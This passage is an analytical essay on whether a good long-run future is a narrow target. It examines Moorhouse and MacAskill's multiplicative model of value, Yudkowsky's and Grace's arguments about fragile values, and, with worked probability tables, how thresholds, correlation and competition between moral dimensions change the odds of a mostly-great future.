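That version makes severe errors very rare, but the essay's examples concern errors that destroy most of a future's value. A factor that is usually near 1 and occasionally near 0 might fit them better. If each factor has a 10% chance of a ruinous error and otherwise equals 1, the share of mostly-great futures is 0.9^N, the same as for pass-or-fail thresholds with 90% odds. With ten factors, that is still about a third of futures. So the case for a narrow target requires evidence about how often serious errors happen on each issue, as well as the claim that value is a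 product.

### Products and thresholds

With graded scores, the product model differs from a conjunctive standard. Like a joint probability, V can't exceed its smallest factor, so V is above a level t only if every score is above t. In this sense the product model contains a set of necessary thresholds, but clearing them all is not enough. With five uniform factors, the mostly-great level is 0.32. About 14% of futures score above 0.32 on every factor, but only 0.6% have a product above it.

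For example, five scores of 0.7 multiply to only 0.17, even though each is more than twice the required 0.32. To reach 0.32, the five scores must have a geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) of about 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 on every factor would therefore guarantee a mostly-great future, but it would be too strict, as only about 0.03% of futures meet it. Many of the other mostly-great futures make up for a weaker score with stronger ones. Four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.5, for instance, multiply to 0.33.

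The product model is more forgiving than a conjunctive standard because a slightly lower score always means only a slightly lower value, and strength in one respect can partly offset weakness in another. But it is harsher on small shortfalls, because they accumulate. A future that comfortably passes every threshold in the conjunctive model can still lose most of its value in the product model through a series of mild disappointments, none of which would look like a moral catastrophe. This adds to the risk described in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, which claims that getting a single issue wrong could be enough to lose "much or most achievable value".

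### The analogies with wealth and wellbeing

Some pairs of factors must multiply. If the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it, that value equals the number of beings times their average wellbeing, so a huge population with lives barely worth living, or a tiny population of blissful ones, scores low. Moorhouse and MacAskill use total utilitarianism as an example for this reason. They extend the model to happiness, autonomy and diversity, where no such identity holds. A future of happy, free clones might be far from ideal, but that is a moral judgement, and someone could accept it without thinking that the three goods multiply.

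Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the general pattern with personal wealth. They say wealth is roughly lognormally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A product of many independent factors tends to have this distribution, because its logarithm is a sum of many independent terms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. People who do well on every factor that contributes to wealth end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of them.

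The study that "No Easy Eutopia" cites is a weaker match than this suggests. Clementi and Gallegati, in *Pareto's Law of Income Distribution*, examined household income, not wealth, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany between 1980 and 2002. They found that a lognormal curve fits the incomes of the bottom 97–99% of people, while those of the top 1–3% follow a power law, with more very high incomes than a lognormal curve would predict. They suggest that different mechanisms shape incomes in the two groups, and that returns on financial assets play a large part at the top. Best feasible futures are by definition at the extreme top of their distribution, which is where the lognormal pattern fails for income. The power law makes income weaker evidence that the best outcomes come from multiplying factors, though it doesn't make extreme success any less exceptional.

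Even a perfect fit would show only how a quantity of money arises. Multiplication is part of that process because investment returns compound. Income data can't show whether happiness and diversity multiply, because that is a question about what is valuable. The analogy can even support adding the factors instead. If a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their wealth, then factors that multiply to determine their wealth add up in their effect on wellbeing.

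The essay's analogy with individual lives is more relevant because it concerns value directly. A person might have good relationships, material comfort and satisfying work but suffer from chronic pain or severe depression. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this person's wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of the few people for whom everything goes well.

This does distinguish a product from an average. Suppose scores are uniformly distributed across the population, and one person has four scores of 0.95 and one of 0.1. The average of these scores is 0.78, which is much closer to the 99.99th percentile of averages (0.92) than to the median (0.5). Their product is 0.08, which is much closer to the median product (0.009) than to the 99.99th percentile (0.64). Anyone who shares the judgement about the depressed person therefore has some reason to prefer the product.

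This is only a limited reason to accept the model, however. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer no data on wellbeing, and an average that gave mental health a very large weight would give the same result. Depression also tends to damage relationships, work and physical health, so the person may really have several low scores. Much of the loss would then come from correlation between factors rather than multiplication. A society also differs from a person because its flaws can affect only some of its members. If one region of a future civilisation bans the most valuable goods, the rest need not lose anything, whereas a person in severe pain can't easily confine it to one part of their life.

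### Moral views that are fussy about resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument, which does not depend on the product model. They call a moral view "fussy" if it makes mostly-great futures very rare without special effort, and they argue that most plausible views are fussy because of how they value resources. If value grows in proportion to resources without limit, a mostly-great future must use most of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that civilisation could affect, and must devote them to something close to the most valuable use. The same is true if value has an upper limit for the universe as a whole, because humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that value is still roughly proportional to resources. A low limit on the value that humanity itself can add makes enough good easier to achieve. But if such a view counts good and bad things separately, even a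 minute proportion of bad things across a vast civilisation can outweigh most of the good. Only views with a low limit that first subtract the bad from the good seem easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find these implausible on other grounds, partly because a tiny change in the balance could move a future from as bad as extinction to near-best. They connect the two arguments only in a footnote, where they remark that if the value of a use of resources is itself a product of many dimensions, a few uses will be far better than the rest.

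## Does one failure spoil the whole future?

The first premise of the narrow-target argument is that a good future must clear every threshold on the list. Nussbaum defends a similar requirement for justice within a nation. For the long-run future, the best-known argument for one is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, argues that human values have many parts and that a mind with all but one of them could produce a future worth almost nothing.

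### Minds with one value missing

His main example is boredom, by which he means the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind that shares almost everything people care about but lacks this desire might find one excellent experience and replay it forever, across all the space it can reach.

Yudkowsky also describes a mind that values enjoyable feelings but not their connection to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another mind, which values everything except conscious experience, would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

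He concludes, "A single blow and all value shatters," but immediately adds that this is true of several values, not all. For the premise to hold, it must be true of every dimension on the list. Listing only the essential dimensions would satisfy the premise but shorten the list. If novelty, contact with reality and consciousness were the only essential ones, and each independently had a 90% chance of meeting its threshold, 73% of futures would meet all three.

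*Value is Fragile* also makes the factual claim that boredom would not arise by itself in most other minds. An agent that learns efficiently explores for a while and then sticks with the best option it has found, so most goal-directed minds would end up repeating themselves. This bears on how likely a future is to clear the threshold for novelty, but not on whether a repetitive future is worthless, which is an ethical question.

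People can reasonably disagree about whether replaying a single experience over and over would spoil the future. If the experience is blissful, a hedonist who counts every replay in full will find nothing missing. But if exact repetition adds nothing, a trillion replays are worth no more than one, and the future has lost nearly all its value. A future without consciousness is a more persuasive example, because happiness requires someone to feel it, and most people would doubt that knowledge or friendship is worth much if nobody is aware of anything.

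All three examples remove a value completely, whereas a threshold for "good enough" is well above zero. If a future with no novelty is ruined, it doesn't follow that one with slightly too little novelty is ruined too. Lower thresholds are also easier to clear. In the toy model with ten uniform factors, a score below 0.1 on any factor removes more than 90% of the value, and about 35% of futures avoid all such scores. A score below 0.5 removes more than half the value, and only 0.1% of futures avoid those. Anyone who uses near-total losses to justify a threshold therefore has to use the odds of avoiding such losses, which are much higher.

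### Grace's reply

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace, who founded the AI Impacts project, replied to the fragility argument. She doubts that even a slight mismatch between a description of a good future and what is truly good would destroy all of that future's value. She says the usual examples leave out one value entirely, which is like describing a face without mentioning nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on pictures instead produces faces that are a little wrong in many places, but most of them still look like faces. She guesses that values learned in a similar way would also be slightly off, and that this would destroy much less of the future's value.

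Both essays are about AI systems that pursue an imperfect version of human values, but Grace's distinction applies to any future. Even if a future's value is the product of its scores on each dimension, a future that scores 0.98 on each of ten dimensions has 82% of the maximum value, while one that scores 1 on nine and 0 on the tenth has none. Her reply is weaker when there are many dimensions, because scores of 0.98 on fifty dimensions multiply to 0.36, so slight errors on every dimension lose most of the value.

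It also does not show that complete omissions are rare. The Romans in Williams's example gave slaves almost none of the protection they thought citizens deserved, and they had learned their values from one another in the ordinary way. Neither essay settles the empirical question of how often future societies would leave out something essential.

### Losing a lot, or losing nearly everything

A failure that loses 51% of the future's value rules out a mostly-great future just as surely as one that loses 99%. But showing that a failure would lose a lot of value supports a different conclusion from showing that it would lose nearly all of it.

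Suppose the future has ten independent dimensions, with a 90% chance of meeting the threshold on each, and every missed threshold multiplies the future's value by the same fraction. The best feasible future meets every threshold.

| Value left after one miss | Share of futures that are mostly-great | Average value, relative to a best feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 35% |
| 10% | 35% | 39% |
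| 49% | 35% | 59% |
| 51% | 74% | 61% |
| 80% | 99% | 82% |

In the first three rows, a single failure always keeps a future from being mostly great, so the share of mostly-great futures stays at 35% while the average value rises from 35% to 59%. Mostly-great futures can therefore be rare even if each failure removes only a little over half of a future's value, but for the future to be worth little on average, each failure must remove nearly all of it.

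Between the third and fourth rows, the value lost to a miss falls from 51% to 49%. The share of mostly-great futures doubles, but the average value hardly changes. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is nothing magical about the 50% mark, and that going from 45% to 55% of the best feasible value is no more of an improvement than going from 10% to 20%. A count of mostly-great futures can hide this, because it treats a future at 49% the same as one at zero.

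### Allowing a few misses

Suppose a future counts as good if it clears most of the thresholds, and it doesn't matter which ones it misses. The chance of clearing exactly nine out of ten is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 39%, because any of the ten could be the one missed. That is higher than the 35% chance of clearing them all. In general, the chance of clearing at least k of n independent thresholds is

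P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summing over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j dimensions out of n. For ten dimensions it gives:

| Per-dimension odds (p) | All ten | At least nine | At least eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 38% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 74% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 91% | 99% |

If each dimension has a 90% chance of going well, a good future is less likely than not when every dimension must succeed, probable when one may fail, and very likely when two may fail. Much of the argument's force therefore comes from requiring success on every dimension. If each chance is 50%, allowing two failures still leaves only about a one-in-eighteen chance of a good future, so a more lenient standard doesn't help much when most dimensions are hard.

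If a good future has to clear only a certain share of the thresholds, a longer list makes good futures rarer only when that share is higher than the share futures typically clear. With a 90% chance of clearing each threshold, going from ten dimensions to fifty makes clearing all of them far less likely, but it raises the chance of clearing at least 80% of them from 93% to 99%, because the share cleared tends to be closer to 90% when the list is longer. The chance of clearing at least 95% of them, which is above that average, falls from 39% with twenty dimensions to 6% with a hundred.

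Yudkowsky's view that some values are essential and others are not suggests a mixed standard. Suppose a future must meet three essential thresholds and may miss up to two of seven others, and each threshold has a 90% chance of being met. The future then has a 71% chance of success, compared with 73% if only the three essential thresholds counted. The effective n is therefore close to the number of essential dimensions, and each dimension needs its own argument for being counted as essential.

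### Averages and products

When scores are graded, the question becomes how to combine them into one value. The table below uses five independent uniform scores and the essay's definition of mostly-great. Only the rule for combining the scores changes from row to row.

| Value of a future | Score of a best feasible future | Score needed to be mostly-great | Share that are mostly-great |
|---|---|---|---|
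| Average of the five scores | 0.92 | 0.46 | 62% |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 0.91 | 0.46 | 35% |
| Lowest of the five scores | 0.84 | 0.42 | 6.5% |
| Product of the five scores | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.6% |

The average makes mostly-great futures about a hundred times as common as the product does. With ten factors the gap widens to 84% against 0.08%, because more factors pull the average towards 0.5, well above half the benchmark, and give the product more chances to shrink. We can't work out which rule is right from how likely each score is, so anyone who relies on the product has to defend it on ethical grounds.

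One way to choose between multiplying and averaging is to ask whether an improvement on one dimension still matters when another is at zero. Under the product, making people happier adds nothing if they have no freedom, and a joyful society without freedom is worth no more than extinction. Under the average, a universe without consciousness could score 1 on the other four dimensions and so reach 0.8. Both results are hard to believe. Multiplication seems right for conditions that other goods depend on, as happiness depends on consciousness, but it is much less obviously right for goods that are worth having on their own. A plausible rule would probably multiply some dimensions and add others.

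Caring about weak dimensions is not enough to justify using the product either, because the geometric mean also penalizes them. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product, so it ranks futures in the same order and also gives zero to a future that scores zero on any dimension. Yet 35% of futures are mostly-great under the geometric mean, compared with 0.6% under the product.

What separates them is how much risk an improvement is worth. A future that scores 0.7 on all five dimensions has a geometric mean of 0.7 and a product of about 0.17. On the scale of gambles, someone who uses the geometric mean thinks that raising every score to 1 would be worth a risk of extinction of up to 30%. Someone who uses the product thinks it would be worth a risk of up to 83%. People who agree that a good future must do well in every respect may still find the second figure far too high. (A score of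 0.5 on one dimension also means a milder flaw under the geometric mean, so nobody can estimate how common such scores are before settling on a rule.)

Valuing a future only by its score on its worst dimension also gives more mostly-great futures than multiplying all five scores, because the other four scores reduce the product further.

### Futures worse than extinction

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that the toy model restricts every factor to values between 0 and 1, so no future in it can be worse than extinction. The post argues that humanity could easily produce a worse one, for instance by spreading wild-animal suffering across the universe, denying moral consideration to digital beings, or punishing wrongdoers excessively. If so, making humanity more powerful could do harm.

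The restriction applies to the toy model, not the scale. Elsewhere in the same essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three versions of utilitarianism and, for illustration, give the worst feasible future a value of −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third.

Simply allowing negative factors would make the product an unreliable measure of value, because two negatives make a positive. If people are miserable and enslaved, so that happiness and freedom both score −0.5, the product is +0.25. With five independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, half of all futures have a positive value, but fifteen out of sixteen of these have two or four negative factors. Improvements can also lower the product. If happiness stays at −0.5, raising freedom from 0.5 to 1 changes the product from −0.25 to −0.5, so giving miserable people more freedom would count as making their future worse.

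Multiplication still works if only one factor can be negative and the others measure amounts. Total utilitarianism has this form because it multiplies average wellbeing, which can fall below zero, by the number of beings, which can't. On that view, a larger population of miserable beings is worse, as the multiplication implies. For a longer list of goods, it is better to measure good and bad things separately and subtract. The result then depends heavily on their relative weight. MacAskill tentatively estimates, in unpublished work, that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things. A future with 0.3 units of good and 0.05 units of bad is worth 0.1 at the lower weight and −0.2 at the higher one.

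If value has an upper limit, the ranking of two futures can also depend on whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying that limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and none of bad. Suppose x units of good add x/(1 + x) to a future's value, which is always less than 1, and x units of bad subtract the same amount. If we apply the formula to good and bad separately, the first future is worth 0.91 − 0.50, or 0.41, and the second is worth 0.83. If we subtract first, the first future has 9 units of good, worth 0.90, and ranks above the second.

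When good and bad are limited separately, one small failure can spoil a whole future. If one star system of flourishing lives is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, then one star system of equally intense misery lowers the future's value by half of the maximum. A civilisation that fills 10²² star systems, all flourishing except for one of misery, would still fail to be mostly-great. This supports a strict threshold for avoiding misery, but not for novelty or freedom, because having too little of a good thing isn't the same as having a bad one. Many people will take the result as a reason to reject the formula.

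Moorhouse replied to a similar criticism in April 2026, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. A commenter named James had suggested that the series assumes a positive future by default. Moorhouse agreed that it doesn't discuss negative futures. He said that he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused on making good futures better, not because they think negative futures are very unlikely or can be ignored. MacAskill says much the same in the introduction to the series, and adds that preventing astronomical amounts of suffering might be the top priority on some values.

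That is a reasonable defence of the narrow-target claim, which depends on how many futures reach half the best feasible value. If some of the futures near zero are in fact far below zero, the number of mostly-great ones stays the same. The omission matters more for average value, and therefore for deciding what to work on. Suppose 95% of the futures in which humanity survives are worth 10% of the best on average, and the other 5% are as bad as the best is good. The overall average is then 4.5%. If the worst futures are worth −10,000, as on the third of the utilitarian views, even a chance of about one in 100,000 cancels the value of all the others, and a higher chance makes survival worse than extinction in expectation.

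## When the dimensions rise and fall together

If each of ten thresholds has a 90% chance of being cleared and the dimensions are independent, the chance of clearing all ten is 35%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

### How far the chance can move

Suppose there are a hundred futures and ten thresholds, and each threshold is missed by ten futures. If the same ten futures miss every threshold, the other ninety clear them all. If a different ten miss each threshold, every future misses exactly one and none clears all ten. Futures miss one threshold on average in both cases. Dependence changes only how the misses are spread across futures, but that determines how many futures have no misses and so meet a conjunctive standard.

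The same reasoning gives limits for any list. The upper limit is the smallest of the per-dimension odds, with or without independence. For the lower limit, add up the chances of failure on each dimension. The chance of missing at least one threshold can't exceed this total, which counts a future several times if it misses several thresholds. The total is n − Σp, where Σp is the sum of the per-dimension odds, so

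max(0, Σp − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest p.

These limits are known as the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. For ten dimensions with equal odds they are:

| Per-dimension odds (p) | Lowest possible chance | Chance if independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 11% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
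| 0.95 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

The lowest possible chance of clearing every threshold is zero whenever futures miss one or more thresholds on average, and it rises quickly as that average falls below one. With ten dimensions at odds of 0.95 each, at least half of all futures clear the whole list, however the dimensions are related. At 0.99, the figure for independent dimensions is almost the worst case, so someone who is confident of those odds on all ten hardly needs to worry about dependence. The narrow-target argument needs longer lists or lower odds, and the range of possible chances is then very wide. With fifty dimensions at 0.9, independence gives a 0.5% chance, but the chance could be anything from zero to 90%.

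### When multiplying gives too low a figure

Two events are positively dependent if the chance of both is higher than the product of their separate chances. Even if every pair of dimensions is positively dependent, the chance of clearing all the thresholds can be lower than the product of their separate chances. Suppose that out of a hundred equally likely futures, 20 clear only the thresholds for freedom and happiness, 20 only those for freedom and diversity, 20 only those for happiness and diversity, and 40 clear none. Each threshold has a 40% chance of being cleared. Each pair has a 20% chance, which is more than the 16% it would have if the thresholds were independent. But the chance of clearing all three is zero, which is less than the product of 6.4%.

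A stronger condition does guarantee the result. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, call a set of random variables "associated" if any two non-decreasing functions of them have non-negative covariance. They developed the idea further in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). For thresholds, the condition concerns descriptions that stay true if a future clears additional thresholds, such as "clears the threshold for freedom" or "clears at least six". If the dimensions are associated, learning that a future fits one such description never makes it less likely to fit another. The three-threshold example fails this condition because a future that clears the threshold for freedom never clears both of the others.

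The proof takes two steps. Compare "clears the first threshold" with "clears all the others". Both descriptions stay true when a future clears more thresholds, so under association

P(all) ≥ p₁ × P(clears thresholds 2 to n).

Any subset of an associated set is also associated, so the same step applies to the remaining thresholds until only single ones are left. The result is

P(all) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ.

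If the dimensions are associated, the chance of meeting every threshold is at least the product of the separate chances of meeting each one, which is its value under independence. By the same argument, the chance of failing on every dimension is at least the product of the separate chances of failure.

Esary and colleagues also prove that independent variables are associated, and that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are associated too. The dimensions are therefore associated if they all depend on a set of independent causes, such as wealth, the quality of public debate and luck, and more of any cause never hurts any dimension. If a cause helps one dimension and harms another, the dimensions may not be associated.

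The three mathematicians worked at Boeing and wanted to estimate how reliable machines were. For a machine that stops when any part fails, their lower bound is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. They call the bound conservative, which is usually what engineers want, and a good approximation when the parts are fairly reliable. In the narrow-target argument, underestimating the chance of success favours the conclusion, so it isn't a safe error.

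Positive dependence can make success less likely when the standard allows some misses. Suppose a future must meet at least eight of ten thresholds and has a 90% chance of meeting each. If the thresholds are independent, it has about a 93% chance of qualifying. If all ten succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 90%. Dependence helps most under a strict standard, because it concentrates the misses in fewer futures.

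### A shared cause of success

Suppose a sound process of collective reflection has a 30% chance of coming about, and that it would set all ten dimensions right. Without it, each dimension independently has a 50% chance of success. The odds on each dimension are then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Someone who knew only these odds and assumed independence would put the chance of clearing all ten at 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%. The true chance is

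0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5¹⁰,

which is about 30%, or 22 times as high.

The difference comes from the conditional probabilities that the chain rule multiplies together. A future has a 65% chance of clearing the first threshold. If it does, that is some evidence that the reflection took place, and its chance of clearing the second rises to 73%. After it clears five, its chance of clearing a sixth is 97%, and after nine, its chance of clearing a tenth is 99.8%. If the dimensions were independent, the chance would stay at 65% for each threshold.

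The length of the list also stops mattering much. With fifty dimensions, assuming independence gives a chance of less than one in a billion, but the true chance is still 30%. The true chance depends almost entirely on how likely the reflection is, so listing more ways to fail does not narrow the target.

This result requires the shared cause to be nearly perfect. If reflection raises the probability of success on each dimension only to 0.9, the chance of clearing all ten is about 10.5%. That is still far above the 0.8% that independence would give, but with fifty dimensions it drops to 0.15%. If a good process leaves a separate 10% risk on every dimension, the chance of clearing them all still falls geometrically as dimensions are added, though more slowly.

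A shared cause of failure has a much weaker effect. Suppose there is an 11% chance of some disaster, such as a permanent tyranny, that ruins all ten dimensions, and that otherwise each independently has a 73% chance of success. Each dimension again has a 65% chance of success overall, and the correlation between any two is the same as in the reflection example, about 0.23. But the chance of clearing all ten is only 3.8%, because in most futures the disaster doesn't happen and ten separate things still have to go right. Knowing how strongly the dimensions are correlated is therefore not enough to estimate the chance of clearing all ten, which depends most on whether there is a realistic condition under which nearly everything goes right.

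(Uncertainty about the true odds can create the same kind of dependence, even between dimensions that have no cause in common.)

### Correlated scores in the product model

In the toy model in "No Easy Eutopia", the scores are independent. At the opposite extreme, they are all identical. With five factors, the value is then U⁵, where U is a single uniform score. The mean of Uᴺ is 1/(N + 1), so the mean value with five factors is 1/6 instead of 1/32. The median also rises, from 0.009 to 0.031.

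| Factors | Mean value, independent | Mean value, identical | Mostly-great, independent | Mostly-great, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 16% | 29% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 4% | 21% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/6 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 0.08% | 6.7% |

With five factors, the 99.99th percentile, which sets the threshold for a mostly-great future, rises from 0.64 to almost 1 as correlation increases. If it had stayed at 0.64, about 20% of futures would be mostly-great rather than 13%.

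Even perfect correlation doesn't make mostly-great futures common, because mild shortfalls still multiply across factors. With five factors, a future needs a score of about 0.87 on all of them. But under perfect correlation, the share of futures that are mostly great falls slowly as factors are added, and it takes 70 factors to bring that share below 1%, the essay's mark for a narrow target.

With five factors, much weaker dependence is enough to cross that mark. If all five share one score in a tenth of futures and are independent in the rest, about 1.4% of futures are mostly-great. The essay's examples of how easy it is to go wrong can't rule out this much dependence.

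Long lists are even more sensitive to correlation. The figure of 10⁻²⁰ in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* depended on the factors being independent. If 200 factors moved together perfectly, the average would be 1/201, or about 0.5%.

MacAskill himself writes in *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay in the same series, that correlating the factors "can dramatically improve the expected value of the future" without improving any of them on average. A footnote gives the comparison between 1/6 and 1/32. He is discussing whether to help responsible people gain influence. If those in power make better decisions in general, they will do better on many issues at once, which raises the expected value under the product model.

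He adds that spreading a fixed amount of improvement evenly over the factors gives a higher product than putting it all into one, which is another reason to favour such broad improvements. This effect is small, and correlation can affect the mean value far more. Raising the average score on each of five independent factors from 0.5 to 0.52 lifts the mean value from 0.031 to 0.0380, while raising one factor from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts it to 0.0375.

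MacAskill then draws the conclusion, which he calls counterintuitive, that it can be better for a single decision-maker to settle every important question than for many people to settle one each, even if the single decision-maker does somewhat worse on each question on average. In the toy model, this disadvantage can be quite large. If one person has the same score on all five factors, and that score is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum below 1, the average score can fall from 0.5 to about 0.36 before the mean value drops below that of five independent decision-makers.

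He recognises that this argues against his own support for spreading power widely. He finds the argument intriguing but wants people to be careful with it, because centralised power has a terrible record.

There are also reasons for doubt within the model. A single ruler would decide every question but wouldn't necessarily be equally good at all of them. Someone might treat digital beings well but have a disastrous view of population ethics. The scores also stop at zero, so in the model a ruler who gets everything wrong does little more damage than one who gets a single thing completely wrong. If futures can be worse than extinction, uniformly bad decisions may do much more harm than the model allows.

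The benefit of correlation also depends on multiplying the scores. If a future's value is the average of its scores instead, correlation leaves the expected value at 0.5. With five factors, correlation lowers the share of mostly-great futures from 62% to 50%, because strong scores no longer offset weak ones.

### Dimensions that compete

Dependence can also lower the chance of a good future. In *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983) define the opposite condition, negative association, in which any non-decreasing function of one group of variables has a covariance of zero or less with any non-decreasing function of a separate group. Under this condition, the chance of clearing every threshold is at most the product of the chances of clearing each one. Their examples include the Dirichlet distribution, which describes how a fixed total divides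 into shares and so fits dimensions that compete for the same resources.

Suppose a fixed stock of resources is divided among five aims, every division is equally likely, and each aim needs at least a share s. Any given aim gets enough with probability (1 − s)⁴, and all five do with probability (1 − 5s)⁴ when s is at most a fifth.

| Share each aim needs | Chance that one aim gets enough | Independent product for all five | True chance for all five |
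|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 67% | 66% |
| 10% | 66% | 12% | 6.3% |
| 15% | 52% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 41% | 1.2% | 0% |

Competition hardly matters if each aim needs only a small share of resources, but if each needs a fifth or more, they practically never all succeed, even though each one quite often gets enough. How much competition matters for the long-run future therefore depends on how large a share each aim needs. A rich civilisation could easily spare 2% of its resources for wilderness. But on the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill call fussy about resources, a mostly-great future requires putting almost all resources to one very specific use, so any other aim that needs a large share competes directly with it.

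Many dimensions can't all be strongly opposed to one another. If freedom works against equality and equality works against diversity, freedom and diversity will tend to rise together. With ten dimensions, the average correlation between pairs can't be lower than −1/9, or about −0.11, because the variance of their sum would otherwise be negative. Yet even that small correlation can reduce the chance of clearing all ten thresholds to zero, from 35% if they were independent. This happens when each threshold is missed in a different ten of a hundred futures. A positive correlation of the same size has a milder effect in a simple model. If all ten dimensions share one result in a ninth of futures and are independent in the rest, the chance is 41%.

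### Which issues share a cause?

Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why future decision-makers might treat digital beings badly. They might hold the wrong moral beliefs, or hold the right ones and not care. Wishful thinking, helped along by AI advisers with biased training, might persuade them that digital beings are mere tools. Or some people might have the right beliefs and motives but live under a political system that lets others overrule them.

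None of these causes is specific to digital beings. People who don't care what is right about digital minds probably won't care much about suffering or later generations either, and biased advisers could mislead them on those subjects too. So success on the treatment of digital beings, the theory of wellbeing, population ethics and discounting is plausibly correlated to some degree. Another item on the essay's list, fixing values permanently before enough reflection, looks more like a cause of failure on the other dimensions than a separate dimension.

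The stranger questions about acausal trade, simulations and infinite value probably form a separate group, because they all require skill at unfamiliar philosophy. A civilisation could have plenty of that skill but bad motives, or good motives but little of the skill.

MacAskill relies on shared causes elsewhere in the series. When he compares work on survival with work on making the future better, he uses the economist Philip Trammell's point that a world that needs rescuing from extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated and poorly directed, so its future is probably worth less than average even if the rescue succeeds. He also expects that a catastrophe killing billions would leave a culture that is less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded. That would hurt many dimensions at once, but a shared cause of failure like this raises the chance of clearing every threshold on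 a list much less than a shared cause of success does.

Other items on the essay's list pull against each other:

- A society that protects autonomy may have to tolerate some suffering that people choose or refuse to treat.
- If groups are free to live very differently, some may end up with far longer and better lives than others, so diversity can cost equality.
- Full rights for digital beings could give them most of the votes, at the expense of distinctively human values.
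- Designing every life to be as good as possible might produce near-identical lives.

Most of these conflicts are matters of degree, and a threshold requires only enough of each good. A society could limit inequality and still leave room for many ways of life, much as Kerala's free school meals eased the conflict between education and family income. The conflict over digital votes looks harder to ease, because whoever holds the majority can change the rules.

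Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a society could become so anxious to avoid moral error that it becomes meddling and risk-averse and stifles the freedom and openness that progress depends on. The shared cause that protects most dimensions would then damage one of them, and the guarantee from association would no longer apply.

Some apparent conflicts between dimensions are disagreements about which list of dimensions is right. Hedonists and objective-list theorists may want very different futures, but neither group's standard requires both. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable moral views. Treating each view's ideal as a further threshold would turn disagreement between views into a near-impossible standard that nobody holds.

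Positive dependence seems more likely to dominate among the issues where success requires knowledge and good motives, which make up most of the essay's list. If so, the product that assumes independence is probably too low. It is very hard to say by how much, since a sound process of reflection would have to be both fairly likely and highly reliable on every issue to produce anything like the 30% in the example above. MacAskill suggests further research on the related question of how likely a society is to get many things right but some crucial thing wrong, for example by being close to ideal except in its treatment of digital beings. Such societies would be rarer if success had a strong shared cause than if the issues were independent, which implies that they are common.

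### Evidence from poverty surveys

Poverty research measures how often people fall short in each dimension and how often they fall short in several at once. *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2011) proposes a method with two kinds of cutoff. One determines whether a person is deprived in a given dimension, and the other sets how many deprivations make a person poor. If one deprivation is enough, escaping poverty is a conjunctive standard, because a person must meet the cutoff in every dimension.

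In an earlier working paper on the method, Alkire and Foster applied it to a 2000 survey of 19,397 adults in Indonesia. They used eight dimensions: household spending, body weight, schooling, cooking fuel, drinking water, sanitation, sewage disposal and waste disposal. The share of people deprived in each dimension ranged from 17% for body weight to 44% for drinking water. They also used a 2004 survey of 45,884 adults in the United States, with four dimensions: income, health, health insurance and schooling. The share deprived ranged from 12% for income to 18.5% for schooling.

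Multiplying the separate rates and comparing the results with the joint rates in the two surveys gives:

| | Indonesia (eight dimensions) | United States (four dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Deprived in none, if independent | 3.6% | 51% |
| Deprived in none, actual | 16.8% | 60% |
| Deprived in all, if independent | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Deprived in all, actual | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In Indonesia, almost five times as many people cleared every threshold as would be expected if the dimensions were independent. Far more people were also deprived in all eight dimensions: 97 in the survey, compared with an expected two or three. Positive association between the dimensions would produce both differences.

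Alkire and Foster report that the rank correlation between any two of the Indonesian variables never exceeded 0.4, and they call these correlations reasonably low. The spread in the number of deprivations per person implies an average correlation of roughly 0.2 between two pass-or-fail results. Even so, someone who treated the dimensions as "roughly independent" because their pairwise correlations were low would badly underestimate the joint rate.

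If deprivations in spending, body weight and schooling were independent, about 37% of Indonesians would have none of the three. The actual figure was 42%. The gap was much wider when the five household services were included, perhaps because a home with piped water is often in a place that also has drains and waste collection.

However, this is weak evidence about whole futures, because dimensions that rise and fall together across people may not do so across civilisations. The Indonesian figures compare people within one country at one time, where some households are richer than others and some districts have better services. Everyone in the survey lived under the same national government and laws. Possible futures would probably differ in such things, and the figures can't show what happens when they vary.

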